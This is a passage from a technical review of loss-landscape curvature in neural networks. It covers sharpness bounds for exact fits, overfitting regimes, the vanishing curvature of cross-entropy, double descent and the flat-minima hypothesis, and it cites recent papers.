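Liang and colleagues tested this with a network of 2,048 hidden neurons, trained on 512 examples of a linear function of ten inputs, with label noise of variance 1. With a step size of $\eta=0.9$ and no weight decay, the sharpness stayed near its limit of 2.2, which is very low. Yet each neuron was active on at most about 10% of the examples, and the mean squared error against the true function was about 1.105, close to the noise variance. With $\eta=0.01$ and weight decay, the error was 0.055. Both settings changed, but the smaller step size allows a sharpness of up to 200, so it is unlikely to explain the improvement.

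### Data that permit flat exact fits

On a sphere, the curvature cost of fitting noise disappears altogether. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, prove that if all the inputs are distinct points on a sphere of radius 1 and no label is larger than $D$ in size, some network with at most $n$ neurons fits every label exactly and has

$$\text{sharpness}\;\le\;1+\frac{D^2+2}n .$$

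For 100 examples with labels no larger than 3, the bound is 1.11. This exact fit is stable at step sizes up to 1.8, even if the labels are pure noise.

The construction gives each example its own neuron, with input weights that point towards that example and a threshold high enough to keep the neuron inactive on all the others. Rescaling makes each output weight $1$ or $-1$. The output gradients of different examples then overlap only through the shared output constant, so most of the curvature is spread thinly over perpendicular directions. The shared constant accounts for the 1 in the bound. Without this constant, the sharpness would fall towards zero as $n$ grows.

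On a sphere, every data point is at the edge of the data, so a single flat boundary can separate it from the rest. This doesn't work on a line, where a neuron active on one point is also active on every point to one side of it. To fit a label in the middle, the network needs neurons that are active on much of the data, and later neurons must cancel their effect elsewhere.

Liang and colleagues use the term data shatterability for how easily flat boundaries can divide the data into many small groups. For inputs in a ball, spread evenly over all directions, they prove that the guarantees from flatness weaken as more of the data lies near the surface. For inputs that lie on several $m$-dimensional balls inside a larger space, they prove a rate of about $n^{-1/(2m+4)}$, which depends on $m$ and not on the number of input coordinates.

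In one experiment, networks were trained on inputs with 50 coordinates. When the inputs lay on a sphere, gradient descent soon fitted the noisy labels, and the error against the true function was 1.02, close to the noise variance of 1. When the inputs lay on 20 lines, the error was 0.07. Most neurons in the sphere network were active on less than 10% of the data, while many in the lines network were active on 10% to 40%.

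Real images seem to lie between these cases. In another test with 30,000 examples, the same true function generated the labels for two kinds of input. The network quickly fitted the noise when the inputs were Gaussian, which in high dimensions lie close to a sphere, but it resisted overfitting for tens of thousands of steps when the inputs were MNIST digits. The errors were larger on digits that a flat boundary could separate from most of the others.

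The architecture also matters. If the hidden neurons have no biases, every boundary passes through the centre of the sphere, so it cannot isolate a single point. Liang and colleagues note that, for inputs distributed uniformly over the sphere, flatness then guarantees a rate of about $n^{-1/4}$ again.

All these theorems use squared loss. Flatness guarantees less with logistic loss, even for one-dimensional inputs. In *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, Qiao and Wang (2025) find arbitrarily flat solutions that overfit.

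### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

An exact fit can predict well even if fitting the noise greatly increases its curvature. A separate line of research studies how much fitting the noise raises the test error. Mallinar and colleagues (2022) call overfitting benign if the test error of exact fits approaches the lowest possible value as the data grow, tempered if the error settles at a higher but finite value, and catastrophic if it grows without limit. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, is tempered, with an error of roughly twice the lowest possible value.

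For classifiers, *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) describes the difference in terms of information. Every exact fit stores all the randomness in the labels. If 10% of two-class labels are flipped at random, that is about 0.47 bits per example. As the dataset grows, the share of this stored noise that affects predictions at new inputs approaches zero in benign overfitting and a fixed positive fraction in tempered overfitting.

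*Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Joshi, Vardi and Srebro, 2023) studies one-input networks like those of Qiao and colleagues, and considers the exact fit with the smallest weights. If the inputs are equally spaced, overfitting is tempered, meaning that the test error of this fit stays within a constant multiple of the noise, even though the minimum sharpness quadruples each time $n$ doubles. With more data the zigzags become narrower and steeper, which raises the sharpness, but the test error depends on their height, which does not grow.

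Joshi and colleagues prove that, for random inputs, overfitting is tempered with high probability in absolute error but catastrophic in squared error. The large squared error comes from pairs of inputs that happen to lie very close together and have different labels. The line through such a pair is steep. The fit with the smallest weights extends this line beyond the pair to avoid an extra knot, and the extension forms a tall spike. Joining neighbouring points with straight lines would instead keep the function between their labels, and Joshi and colleagues show that overfitting is then tempered in squared error too.

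Noise therefore leaves a lasting error in these one-input exact fits, whereas the error of the stable inexact fits falls towards zero under the conditions given earlier. For exact fits to partly corrupted labels, *Deep lifts* (2026) similarly proves an error bound that stays proportional to the corrupted fraction and does not vanish with more data.

Overfitting can become benign when the input has many dimensions. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves that two-layer classifiers overfit in a tempered way with one input dimension and benignly with many. But according to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), almost all such results for neural networks need many more input dimensions than examples. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (Kondo, 2025) shows that even adding a constant term to a linear classifier can raise the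 number of dimensions needed, most of all when the labels are noisy.

Benign overfitting is compatible with the results on flatness because the two use different measures of error. An exact fit has zero training error, but no predictor can have an expected squared error below $\sigma^2$ on new noisy labels. The gap between the two errors is therefore at least $\sigma^2$ for every exact fit, even a benign one. Error measured against the true function at the training inputs does not vanish either, because an exact fit differs from the true function there by exactly the noise. A benign fit can have narrow spikes at those inputs and still be accurate almost everywhere else. So when stability rules out a gap of $\sigma^2$ or more, it rules out every exact fit to noisy labels, including any that would have predicted well.

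## Cross-entropy: exact fit at infinity and vanishing curvature

Under squared loss, a network with one input can fit noisy labels exactly only where the curvature is high. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, does not require high curvature. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, its loss keeps falling as the predicted probabilities approach 1, and the curvature usually falls too. The sharpness can then be close to zero even if the network has memorised random labels.

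### Why there is no finite minimum

With two classes, let the label $y$ be $1$ or $-1$, and let the network have a single output $f$. The margin is $m=yf$, which is positive when the network classifies the example correctly. The probability on the correct label is $p=1/(1+e^{-m})$, and the loss is

$$-\log p=\log(1+e^{-m}).$$

This two-class form of cross-entropy is called the logistic loss.

Suppose that some choice of parameters makes every margin positive. Doubling the weights and constant of the last layer doubles every margin and so lowers the loss on every example, which means that no such point can be a minimum. Repeated doubling brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. A point that misclassifies an example cannot be a global minimum either, because its average loss is at least $(\log2)/n$. The loss therefore has no global minimum, and it approaches zero only as the outputs grow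 without limit. If identical inputs have different labels, the margins cannot all be positive and the loss cannot approach zero.

Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, calculate how gradient descent approaches this limit in a very small network. The inputs are $-1$, $0$ and $1$, with labels $1$, $-1$ and $1$, so no single threshold separates the classes. The network has two ReLU neurons and three parameters:

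$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(wx+b)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-wx+b)+g .$$

If the parameters stay in the region $|w|>|b|$, which contains every perfect classifier, the total loss after $t$ steps is approximately $5/(\eta t)$. The margins are about $\log(\eta t)$ at the two outer points and $\log(\eta t/3)$ at the middle one. With $\eta=1$, a thousand steps give a loss of about 0.005 and outer margins of about 6.9, and it takes a million steps to double those margins.

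The sharpness in this model also shrinks in proportion to $1/(\eta t)$, so for any fixed step size it eventually falls below $2/\eta$, though it can exceed $2/\eta$ earlier in training. Because the curvature vanishes, the step size can grow without limit. Nguyen and colleagues prove that with steps proportional to $|w|$, the loss falls as $1/(t\log t)$, slightly faster than with constant steps.

### How the loss flattens

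The first derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is $-(1-p)$. Since $p$ itself changes at rate $p(1-p)$, the second derivative is

$$p(1-p).$$

This is the output curvature, the factor by which the loss function scales the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian. For squared loss it is always 1. For the logistic loss it depends on the margin:

| Margin | Probability on the correct label | Loss | Output curvature |
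|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

At a large margin $m$, the cross-entropy loss, its slope and its curvature are all close to $e^{-m}$ in magnitude. Near an exact fit under squared loss, the loss and its slope approach zero, but the curvature with respect to the output stays at 1.

The Hessian of the training loss is

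$$H=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n p_i(1-p_i)\,\nabla f_i\nabla f_i^\top-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i(1-p_i)\,\nabla^2f_i .$$

The first sum is the Gauss-Newton part. The second corresponds to the residual part, with the error in the predicted probability in place of the residual. The weights in both sums shrink to zero as the margins grow.

*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any number of classes, the top eigenvalue tends to zero if the predicted probabilities converge to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and the first and second derivatives of the outputs stay bounded. The proof multiplies each bound on the derivatives by a factor that tends to zero.

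The second condition may not hold, because the parameters usually diverge as the margins grow, and the derivatives can then diverge too. In the model $f=ab$ with label 1, the balanced parameters $a=b=\sqrt m$ have output gradients of squared length $2m$. This grows much more slowly than $e^{-m}$ falls, so the sharpness still drops, from 0.30 at margin 2 to 0.00086 at margin 10. But the parameters $(1000,\,0.01)$ also have a margin of 10, and their sharpness is about 45, so the theorem does not imply that every confident fit is flat.

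Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, argues that the balanced case is typical. In a feedforward network, the derivatives of the outputs are polynomials in the weights, while the factors from cross-entropy shrink exponentially with the outputs. If weight growth raises the margins, the exponential decay should eventually dominate. The argument is heuristic, but it predicts what usually happens late in training.

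### The late fall in sharpness

Cohen and colleagues trained the same small image classifier with squared loss and with cross-entropy, using steps small enough to stay below the edge of stability. With squared loss, the sharpness kept rising to the end of training. With cross-entropy, it rose for most of training and then dropped near the end. At larger step sizes $\eta$, the sharpness first rose to about $2/\eta$ under both losses.

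To find the cause, they trained another network to distinguish aeroplanes from cars and tracked ten training examples. Late in training, the margins of all ten rose and their values of $p(1-p)$ fell. The top eigenvalue of $\tfrac1nJ^\top J$, which leaves out the factors $p(1-p)$, kept rising until training ended, so the outputs were becoming more sensitive to the parameters even as the loss became flatter.

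This late fall requires most examples to have large margins. Large language model pretraining usually stops long before that point, and Rofin and colleagues found that their sharpness proxy rose during pretraining.

In floating-point arithmetic, however, the computed loss can be exactly zero at a finite margin. In the common 32-bit format, this happens when the correct output exceeds the others by more than about 16. The computed gradient for the correct output is then also exactly zero, while the gradients for the wrong outputs remain slightly positive. The gradients therefore do not sum to zero, as they would in exact arithmetic.

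Liu and colleagues show that this imbalance can push the last layer's average weight vector and average input in opposite directions, with each drift reinforcing the other. Eventually some example's margin falls back below the threshold and its gradient reappears. By then Adam has adapted to tiny gradients, so it takes a step more than 40 times as large as its recent ones, and the loss jumps to the level of random guessing. Computing only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic prevented these spikes in their image classifiers.

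In a network with 20 units per hidden layer, 64-bit arithmetic removed the late spikes but not the early ones, which occurred while the sharpness was still large. So a loss spike near an exact fit is not reliable evidence of high curvature.

### Arbitrarily flat fits to random labels

Qiao and Wang prove that vanishing curvature removes the cost of memorising noise. They take $n$ equally spaced inputs in $[-1,1]$ with any labels at all, and a two-layer ReLU network whose output is $\gamma$ at each positive example and $-\gamma$ at each negative one. Between neighbouring inputs the output is almost a straight line. For suitable weights, the sharpness is at most of order

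$$(n^2\gamma+1)\,e^{-\gamma}.$$

The factor $n^2\gamma$ comes from the same zigzag as under squared loss, with $\gamma$ in place of the noise level. Under logistic loss, the output curvature multiplies it by about $e^{-\gamma}$, which shrinks faster than $\gamma$ grows.

The table gives this expression for 100 examples, leaving out the unknown constant. It also gives the expected loss on new labels at the same inputs, if each label has an independent 10% chance of being flipped. A new label then differs from the memorised one 18% of the time, and the loss is about $\gamma$ when it does.

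| Margin $\gamma$ | $(n^2\gamma+1)e^{-\gamma}$ for $n=100$ | Expected loss on new labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 337 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.00041 | 3.6 |

Raising the margin from 10 to 20 lowers the expression by a factor of about 11,000 and doubles the loss on new labels. The lowest achievable loss is 0.33. The classification error rate stays at 18% because the network makes the same decisions at both margins.

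More data barely helps to rule out such fits. The margin at which the expression equals 1 rises only from about 11.7 with 100 examples to about 16.6 with 1,000. Under squared loss, however, the sharpness of an exact fit to noise must grow at least as fast as $n^2$.

Qiao and Wang make bad networks flat by enlarging their outputs, which changes the function. Dinh and colleagues raised a different objection by making good networks sharp through rescaling their layers, which leaves the function unchanged. Rescaling cannot make a bad network arbitrarily flat, because for a fixed function the sharpness has a positive minimum over all rescalings.

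Their result shows that these memorising solutions exist, but in their experiments gradient descent with a constant step size did not converge to them, especially with more examples. They trained networks with 400 hidden neurons on 80, 160 or 400 very noisy examples, and large steps gave simpler functions than small ones. Something about the training other than low sharpness must have kept the network away from the memorising solutions.

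### Where predictions stay uncertain

Flatness still restricts the function where the outputs are moderate. Call a training example uncertain if $|f(x_i)|\le\gamma$, and let $n_\gamma$ be the number of such examples. Qiao and Wang prove that

$$1+2V_\gamma(f)\;\le\;\frac{n}{n_\gamma\,\Gamma(\gamma)}\Big(\text{sharpness}+2x_{\max}\mathcal L\Big),\qquad \Gamma(\gamma)=\frac{e^{-\gamma}}{(1+e^{-\gamma})^2}.$$

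Here $\Gamma(\gamma)$ is the output curvature at margin $\gamma$, and $V_\gamma(f)$ is the weighted total change of slope from the squared-loss theorem, with weights that depend only on the uncertain examples. The inputs lie in $[-x_{\max},x_{\max}]$ with $x_{\max}\ge1$. The bound restricts the function only between the leftmost and rightmost uncertain examples.

The factor in front of the bracket is about 19 if half of the examples have outputs between $-2$ and $2$, and about 300 if half have outputs between $-5$ and $5$ but few are closer to zero. The same sharpness therefore allows a much rougher function in the second case. If a network is confident about every example, the bound is too weak to exclude memorisation.

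Qiao and Wang therefore also assume that the network's expected loss approaches the best possible value as the amount of data grows, however slowly. The network's uncertain examples must then lie close to those of the true function. Under this assumption, flatness improves the guarantee, and the excess loss in the interior of the true function's uncertain region falls at a rate of about $n^{-2/5}$, which they describe as near-optimal. The result also requires that the outputs are bounded, that the true function does not bend too much, and that the network fits the training labels in that region at least as well as the true function does.

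Small weights are one way to satisfy the assumption. For bounded outputs, the gap between training and expected loss is at most of order $(\|\theta\|^2/n^2)^{1/5}$, up to logarithmic factors, so it vanishes if the parameter norm grows more slowly than $n$. The memorising zigzag can have a squared norm of order $n^2\gamma$, which is too large for this bound to help.

### Confidence as an explanation for low sharpness

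Low sharpness near an exact fit under cross-entropy may therefore mean only that the margins are large. Two networks can make identical decisions but differ in sharpness by orders of magnitude because one has larger outputs.

Granziol tested a related prediction, that weight decay should make a classifier sharper because it keeps the outputs small. In logistic regression on MNIST, raising the weight decay from zero to 0.0005 increased the sharpness from 12.3 to 15.8 and the validation accuracy from 93.5% to 94.1%. On CIFAR-100, a wide residual network fitted more than 99.99% of the training images both with and without weight decay. The network trained without weight decay was almost 30 times flatter, but its validation accuracy was more than 5 percentage points lower.

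The logistic regression result is small but easier to interpret than the residual network result, because the residual network uses batch normalisation, which rescales the values that a layer passes on. Shrinking the weights before this rescaling leaves the function the same but raises the curvature, so weight decay can increase the network's sharpness without changing any margin. The experiment does not separate this effect of weight scale from the effect of confidence. Measuring the top eigenvalue of $\tfrac1nJ^\top J$ alongside the sharpness, as Cohen and colleagues did, would remove the direct effect of confidence but not the effect of weight scale.

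### Restoring a finite minimum

With weight decay, the penalty eventually grows faster than the loss can fall, so the best parameters are finite. In the model $f=ab$ with label 1 and penalty $\lambda(a^2+b^2)$, the minimum for small $\lambda$ has $a=b$ and $1-p=2\lambda$.

For $\lambda=0.01$, the margin is 3.9 and the sharpness of the unpenalised loss is 0.13. For $\lambda=0.0001$, the margin is 8.5 and the sharpness is 0.0032. A stronger penalty gives a sharper minimum, as Granziol predicted. As with squared loss, the penalised minimum is not an interpolating minimum of the original loss.

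Label smoothing instead changes the targets, assigning a probability of $1-\alpha$ to the correct class and dividing $\alpha$ among the others. With two classes and $\alpha=0.1$, the loss on each example is lowest at a margin of $\log 9\approx2.2$. A large enough network can reach that margin on every example at once, making the gradient of each example zero. This is a finite interpolating minimum in the gradient sense, although its loss is 0.33. The second sum in the Hessian vanishes, as it does at an exact fit under squared loss, leaving only the Gauss-Newton part.

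The output curvature at this minimum is $0.9\times0.1=0.09$. If the output includes a trainable constant, the sharpness is at least this large. Under squared loss, such a constant gives the lower bound of $2/K$ that Galli and colleagues found for $K$ classes. Under plain cross-entropy, the curvature with respect to the constant falls to zero with $p(1-p)$, so there is no such bound.

In experiments by Liu and colleagues, label smoothing removed the spikes caused by rounding but introduced others. They attribute the new spikes to the edge of stability, because with label smoothing the sharpness no longer vanishes late in training.

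*Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024) analyses the curvature with respect to the last layer's weights and, separately, its inputs. At the best solution, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue is lower with label smoothing than with plain cross-entropy. The curvature is therefore more even across directions, which can make optimisation easier, but it is not necessarily low.

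## Curvature as the model grows past the point of exact fit

As a model grows, its test error often peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which it can first fit every training example exactly, and then falls again. In linear models, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian causes this peak, while the sharpness has no corresponding peak. In trained networks, the sharpness can also peak near the threshold, or it can drop to zero, depending on the loss and the training.

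### Double descent

Classical statistics predicts a U-shaped curve of test error against model size, because small models miss real patterns and larger ones start to fit noise. Belkin and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that test error can fall again past the size at which a model fits its training data exactly, and called this double descent. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports it in networks that learned modular arithmetic from partly wrong answers, across several activation functions, noise levels and optimisers. Networks too small to fit every label often gave the correct answer even for training examples whose labels were wrong. Test error peaked near the size at which networks could first memorise the wrong labels too, and fell again in larger networks.

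### A thousand examples and a growing number of features

The simplest case is a model that computes $p$ fixed random features of its input and trains only the weights that combine them. Its output is linear in those weights, so every minimum is regular. If $Z$ is the matrix of features, with one row for each of the $n$ examples, the Hessian is $\frac1nZ^\top Z$ whether or not the fit is exact. With fewer features than examples, the single minimum generally leaves some error. With more features than examples, the model can fit every label, and the Hessian has $n$ positive eigenvalues and $p-n$ zeros.

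Suppose the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. As $n$ and $p$ grow in a fixed ratio, the smallest and largest nonzero eigenvalues approach

$$\big(1-\sqrt{p/n}\big)^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\big(1+\sqrt{p/n}\big)^2 .$$

Label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ shifts the fitted weights along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by a random amount of variance $\sigma^2/(n\lambda)$. The features of a new example have variance 1 in every direction, so the noise adds

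$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{\lambda_i>0}\frac1{\lambda_i}$$

to the expected squared error on new inputs. Beyond the threshold there are many exact fits, and the formula applies to the one with the smallest weights. Gradient descent reaches this fit if it starts near zero, as *From Approximation to Emergence* notes. For 1,000 examples, the limiting formulas give these values:

| Features $p$ | Smallest nonzero eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue | Error from noise |
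|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.09 | 2.9 | $1.0\,\sigma^2$ |
| 900 | 0.003 | 3.8 | $9\,\sigma^2$ |
| 1,000 | 0 | 4.0 | unbounded |
| 1,100 | 0.002 | 4.2 | $10\,\sigma^2$ |
| 2,000 | 0.17 | 5.8 | $1.0\,\sigma^2$ |
| 4,000 | 1.0 | 9.0 | $0.33\,\sigma^2$ |

The largest eigenvalue rises steadily with the number of features, without a peak at 1,000, where the model begins to fit exactly. The direction of this trend depends on how the features are scaled. Scaling them by $1/\sqrt p$, as many wide networks do, divides every eigenvalue by $p$. The largest then falls from 0.0058 at 500 features to 0.0040 at 1,000 and 0.0029 at 2,000, again without a peak. The smallest nonzero eigenvalue still drops to zero at the threshold.

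Rocks and Mehta (2020), in *Memorizing without overfitting*, explain the small eigenvalue by how the training data spread out. For linear regression, they measured the spread of the training inputs along the direction with the smallest nonzero eigenvalue and divided it by the spread expected in new data. The ratio was 0.7 with fewer features than examples, 0.006 at the threshold and 1.9 with more features than examples. At the threshold, the training points almost coincide along this direction, so a little noise makes the fitted slope far too steep, and new examples fall well outside the narrow range of the training inputs.

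Adding features beyond the threshold widens the spread again. The examples' feature vectors have about the same length and get closer to perpendicular as the number of dimensions grows. In the earlier case of two output gradients of length 1 with inner product $c$, the smaller eigenvalue is $(1-c)/2$, which is near zero only if the gradients almost coincide.

The peak can occur even without noisy labels. Rocks and Mehta show that if the model cannot represent the true function, the part it misses acts like noise and increases the error. They also separate this sensitivity to the training sample from the model's systematic error. In their random-feature model, both decrease past the threshold. In linear regression on the raw inputs, each added parameter comes with a new input feature to learn about, and the systematic error rises.

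Gradient descent takes a long time to reach the worst fit. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 features, the smallest eigenvalue is typically below $10^{-6}$, so at a step size of 0.4 gradient descent needs more than two million steps to remove most of the error in the corresponding direction. Stopping earlier avoids much of the peak, and so does a penalty on the weights. A penalty that adds $\kappa$ to every eigenvalue replaces $1/\lambda_i$ in the sum with $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\kappa)^2$, which is never more than $1/(4\kappa)$.

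Less uniform features can produce more than one peak. *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (2026) finds extra peaks when data augmentation changes the feature matrix.

### The smallest eigenvalue in neural networks

Trained networks do not have independent features, and *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* notes that their Hessians have more large eigenvalues than random matrix theory predicts. Singh, Lucchi and colleagues (2022), in *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks*, use a more general argument. They ask how far the trained parameters would move if the training set contained one more example. To first order, the move is $-\frac1{n+1}H^{-1}g$, where $g$ is the new example's gradient. Averaging the resulting change in loss over possible new examples gives

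$$\text{test loss}\;\approx\;\text{training loss}+\frac1{n+1}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(H^{-1}C\big),$$

where $C$ is the average of $gg^\top$. (If $H$ has zero eigenvalues, they add a small constant to every eigenvalue and let it shrink to zero.) For networks with one output, they derive a lower bound on the test loss that is inversely proportional to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of $H$. The bound accounts for the rise near the threshold but not for how low the error falls afterwards.

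The proof that this eigenvalue reaches zero at the threshold requires two more assumptions. The residual part of the Hessian must vanish at the end of training, and training must not change the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton part by more than a constant factor. If only the last layer is trained, both assumptions hold exactly. In the experiments with fully trained two-layer networks, the smallest nonzero Gauss-Newton eigenvalue ended between 0.3 and 12 times its initial value.

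Their experiments with squared loss agree with the prediction. They trained two- and three-layer ReLU networks for 5,000 epochs on MNIST1D, a small synthetic version of the digit-recognition task with 40 inputs and ten classes. Because the smallest nonzero eigenvalue is hard to estimate, they computed every eigenvalue of the full Hessian in 64-bit arithmetic, which limited them to small networks. For $K$ outputs, the threshold is near $p=Kn$. The test loss peaked there, and the smallest nonzero eigenvalue dropped towards zero at the same network sizes.

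The result also held for shrunken CIFAR-10 and MNIST images, with only 40 training examples and a threshold near 400 parameters. Near the threshold, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue accounted for 86% of the sum of $1/\lambda_i$ on CIFAR-10 and 98% on MNIST. One badly determined direction can therefore dominate the sum, as in the linear model.

Counting parameters can misplace the threshold if some are redundant. In a linear regression with $\beta$ redundant features for every useful one, Singh and colleagues found the peak at $(1+\beta)n$ features instead of $n$. The rank of the Hessian locates the threshold correctly, because the peak occurs where the number of examples, rather than the number of parameters, starts to limit the rank.

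*Cautious optimism for deep parameterized quantum circuits* (2026) reports similar measurements for quantum circuits with adjustable parameters, also on MNIST1D. The smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the output gradients' covariance dipped near the threshold. The largest eigenvalue of the residual part fell as the circuits approached the threshold from below, which supports the assumption that the residual part is negligible there.

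A tiny eigenvalue means that the data barely determine the parameters in one direction, but a single exact fit still has a specific value in that direction. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) compared SGD with the average prediction of many parameter settings, sampled by adding noise to training. The average showed no pronounced peak in test loss. With random labels from ten classes, the test loss of SGD at the peak was about four times that of the average, which stayed near $\log10\approx2.3$, the best possible value for such labels. Their sampling method also favours small weights, which can flatten the peak by itself, so averaging may account for only part of the difference.

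### When the largest eigenvalue peaks too

Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, measured curvature in much larger networks. They trained convolutional networks and ResNet18s at base widths from 1 to 64, using cross-entropy with no batch normalisation or weight decay. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of the training labels randomised, the convolutional networks first fitted every label at width 14 (about 76,000 parameters) and the ResNets at width 5 (about 69,000). The training set had roughly 50,000 images. They also trained a third set of networks on CIFAR-100 with its original labels.

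In all three settings, the trace, the largest eigenvalue and the smallest nonzero eigenvalue peaked near the threshold and then fell, as the test error did. The result for the smallest nonzero eigenvalue is the least certain, because the power iteration that Gamba and colleagues describe finds the largest eigenvalue. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) had earlier found that effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of eigenvalues above a chosen cut-off, rose and fell with the test loss in ResNet18s with 20% label noise.

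The linear model has no peak in sharpness, but it suggests why trained networks could have one. Noise adds exactly as much to the squared length of the fitted weights as to the test error, so the weights are also largest near the threshold. With fixed features, the Hessian does not depend on those weights. If the features are also trained, the output's gradient with respect to the first layer is proportional to the second layer's weights, so large weights make the minimum sharper. Gamba and colleagues found that the weights in almost every layer moved farthest from their initial values near the threshold, although they did not test whether this caused the peak.

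An earlier paper from the same group, *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (Gamba, Englesson and colleagues, 2022), instead measured the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input image, with the parameters held fixed. After 4,000 epochs, this curvature also peaked near the threshold, at width 15 for convolutional networks and 18 for ResNet18s trained with Adam, and was much lower in wider networks.

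The two kinds of curvature are related because the first layer multiplies its weights by the inputs. For squared loss near a minimum, the 2023 paper proves that, up to smaller terms,

$$\frac{x_{\min}^2}{\|W_1\|^2}\cdot\frac1n\sum_i\|\nabla_x\ell_i\|^2\;\le\;2\,\ell_{\max}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H),$$

where $x_{\min}$ is the length of the shortest input, $W_1$ is the first weight matrix and $\ell_{\max}$ is the largest loss on any example. A low trace therefore limits how quickly the loss changes as an image changes. At an exact fit both sides are zero, so the inequality is informative only for nearly exact fits.

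Smoothness around the training images does not guarantee good predictions. In the 2022 experiments, when every CIFAR-10 label was replaced with a random one, the loss around the training images still became smoother in networks wider than the threshold, but test accuracy stayed close to chance. In another experiment, the labels of 20 CIFAR-100 classes were mostly wrong. Test error showed double descent on the other 80 classes but not on those 20. Wide networks predicted the wrong labels smoothly over large regions around the mislabelled images.

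### Peak or collapse under cross-entropy

Singh and colleagues also trained networks with cross-entropy and found the opposite of the 2023 result. The test loss peaked near $p=n$, but every eigenvalue of the Hessian, including the largest, fell almost to zero there. The columns below compare the 2023 experiments (left) with theirs (right).

| | Eigenvalues peak | Eigenvalues collapse |
|---|---|---|
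| Networks | Convolutional networks, ResNet18s | One hidden layer |
| Data | CIFAR-10 with 20% random labels, CIFAR-100 | MNIST1D |
| Epochs | 500 (convolutional), 4,000 (ResNets) | 40,000 |
| Step size | 0.005 and 0.0001, constant | 0.5, falling to 0.21 |
| Training near the threshold | Fits every label only late in training | Loss reaches zero to machine precision |

Curvature under cross-entropy vanishes as the margins grow, so both results can be correct if the networks were measured at different stages of training. In the 2023 experiments, networks near the threshold took a long time to classify every example correctly. Many of their margins were probably still small when training ended, which would keep the curvature high. Wider networks fitted the data sooner and had more time to increase their margins. The small networks on MNIST1D had trained far beyond the stage where margins are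 small.

The difference in stage does not explain why the networks near the threshold became so much more confident than the wider ones on MNIST1D. In the wider networks, doubling training to 80,000 epochs only halved the training loss, which stayed above $10^{-5}$. This is expected when the margins grow slowly, since the loss then falls roughly in proportion to $1/t$. At that rate, the networks near the threshold could not have reached a training loss of zero to machine precision in 40,000 epochs. Their outputs must have grown much faster, perhaps in sudden jumps, which a step size of 0.5 could cause where the curvature is high.

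Singh and colleagues instead propose that SGD finds points with a zero Hessian near the threshold, and that extra parameters prevent or slow this. They call this the vanishing Hessian hypothesis but did not test it. Very large outputs would also explain why they saw the test loss rise sharply near the threshold but the classification error peak only slightly. The networks would have made about as many mistakes, but with far more confidence.

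Comparing the same networks at equal margins, or measuring the top eigenvalue of $\frac1nJ^\top J$ as Cohen and colleagues did, would separate the effect of confidence from that of size. Until someone does either, neither the peak nor the collapse can be treated as a general rule for cross-entropy.

### Width far beyond the threshold

Sharpness need not keep falling as a network grows. *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) trained convolutional networks under µP, a set of rules that rescales the initial weights and step sizes so that updates have a similar effect at every width. The networks' sharpness became independent of width during training, even though the wider networks reached a lower loss.

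*Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) reports similar results for squared loss on 5,000 MNIST images. Under µP, the sharpness was about the same at widths of 200, 400 and 600. It was roughly constant for small step sizes and followed $2/\eta$ for larger ones. Under a different scaling, in which wide networks barely change their features, the sharpness did not follow $2/\eta$ and was highest at initialisation. Comparisons across widths therefore depend on how the weights and step sizes change with width.

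Tests that add random noise to the parameters can also make wide networks look flatter than they are. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) found that wider networks tolerated a random perturbation of fixed length much better, largely because it was spread over more parameters. Near a minimum, a random perturbation of length $d$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12d^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)/p$ on average, where $H$ is the Hessian of the loss and $p$ is the number of parameters. Doubling $p$ therefore halves this increase even if the trace and the sharpness stay the same.

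## Does a flatter exact fit predict better on new data?

All exact fits to a data set have the same training loss, so it cannot be used to identify which of them will predict well. According to the flat-minima hypothesis, curvature can be used instead, because networks at flatter minima make smaller errors on new examples. Several arguments support this hypothesis, and it has been proved for particular models. But some of the flattest exact fits do not generalise at all beyond their training examples, and in experiments with trained networks, flatter minima have higher test accuracy in some cases and lower in others.

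### Arguments for the hypothesis

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed the hypothesis that flatter minima predict better on new data in the 1990s. They wrote a training algorithm that used approximate second derivatives to search for flat minima. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) reports that this algorithm gave the smallest gap between training and test performance on two-class problems.

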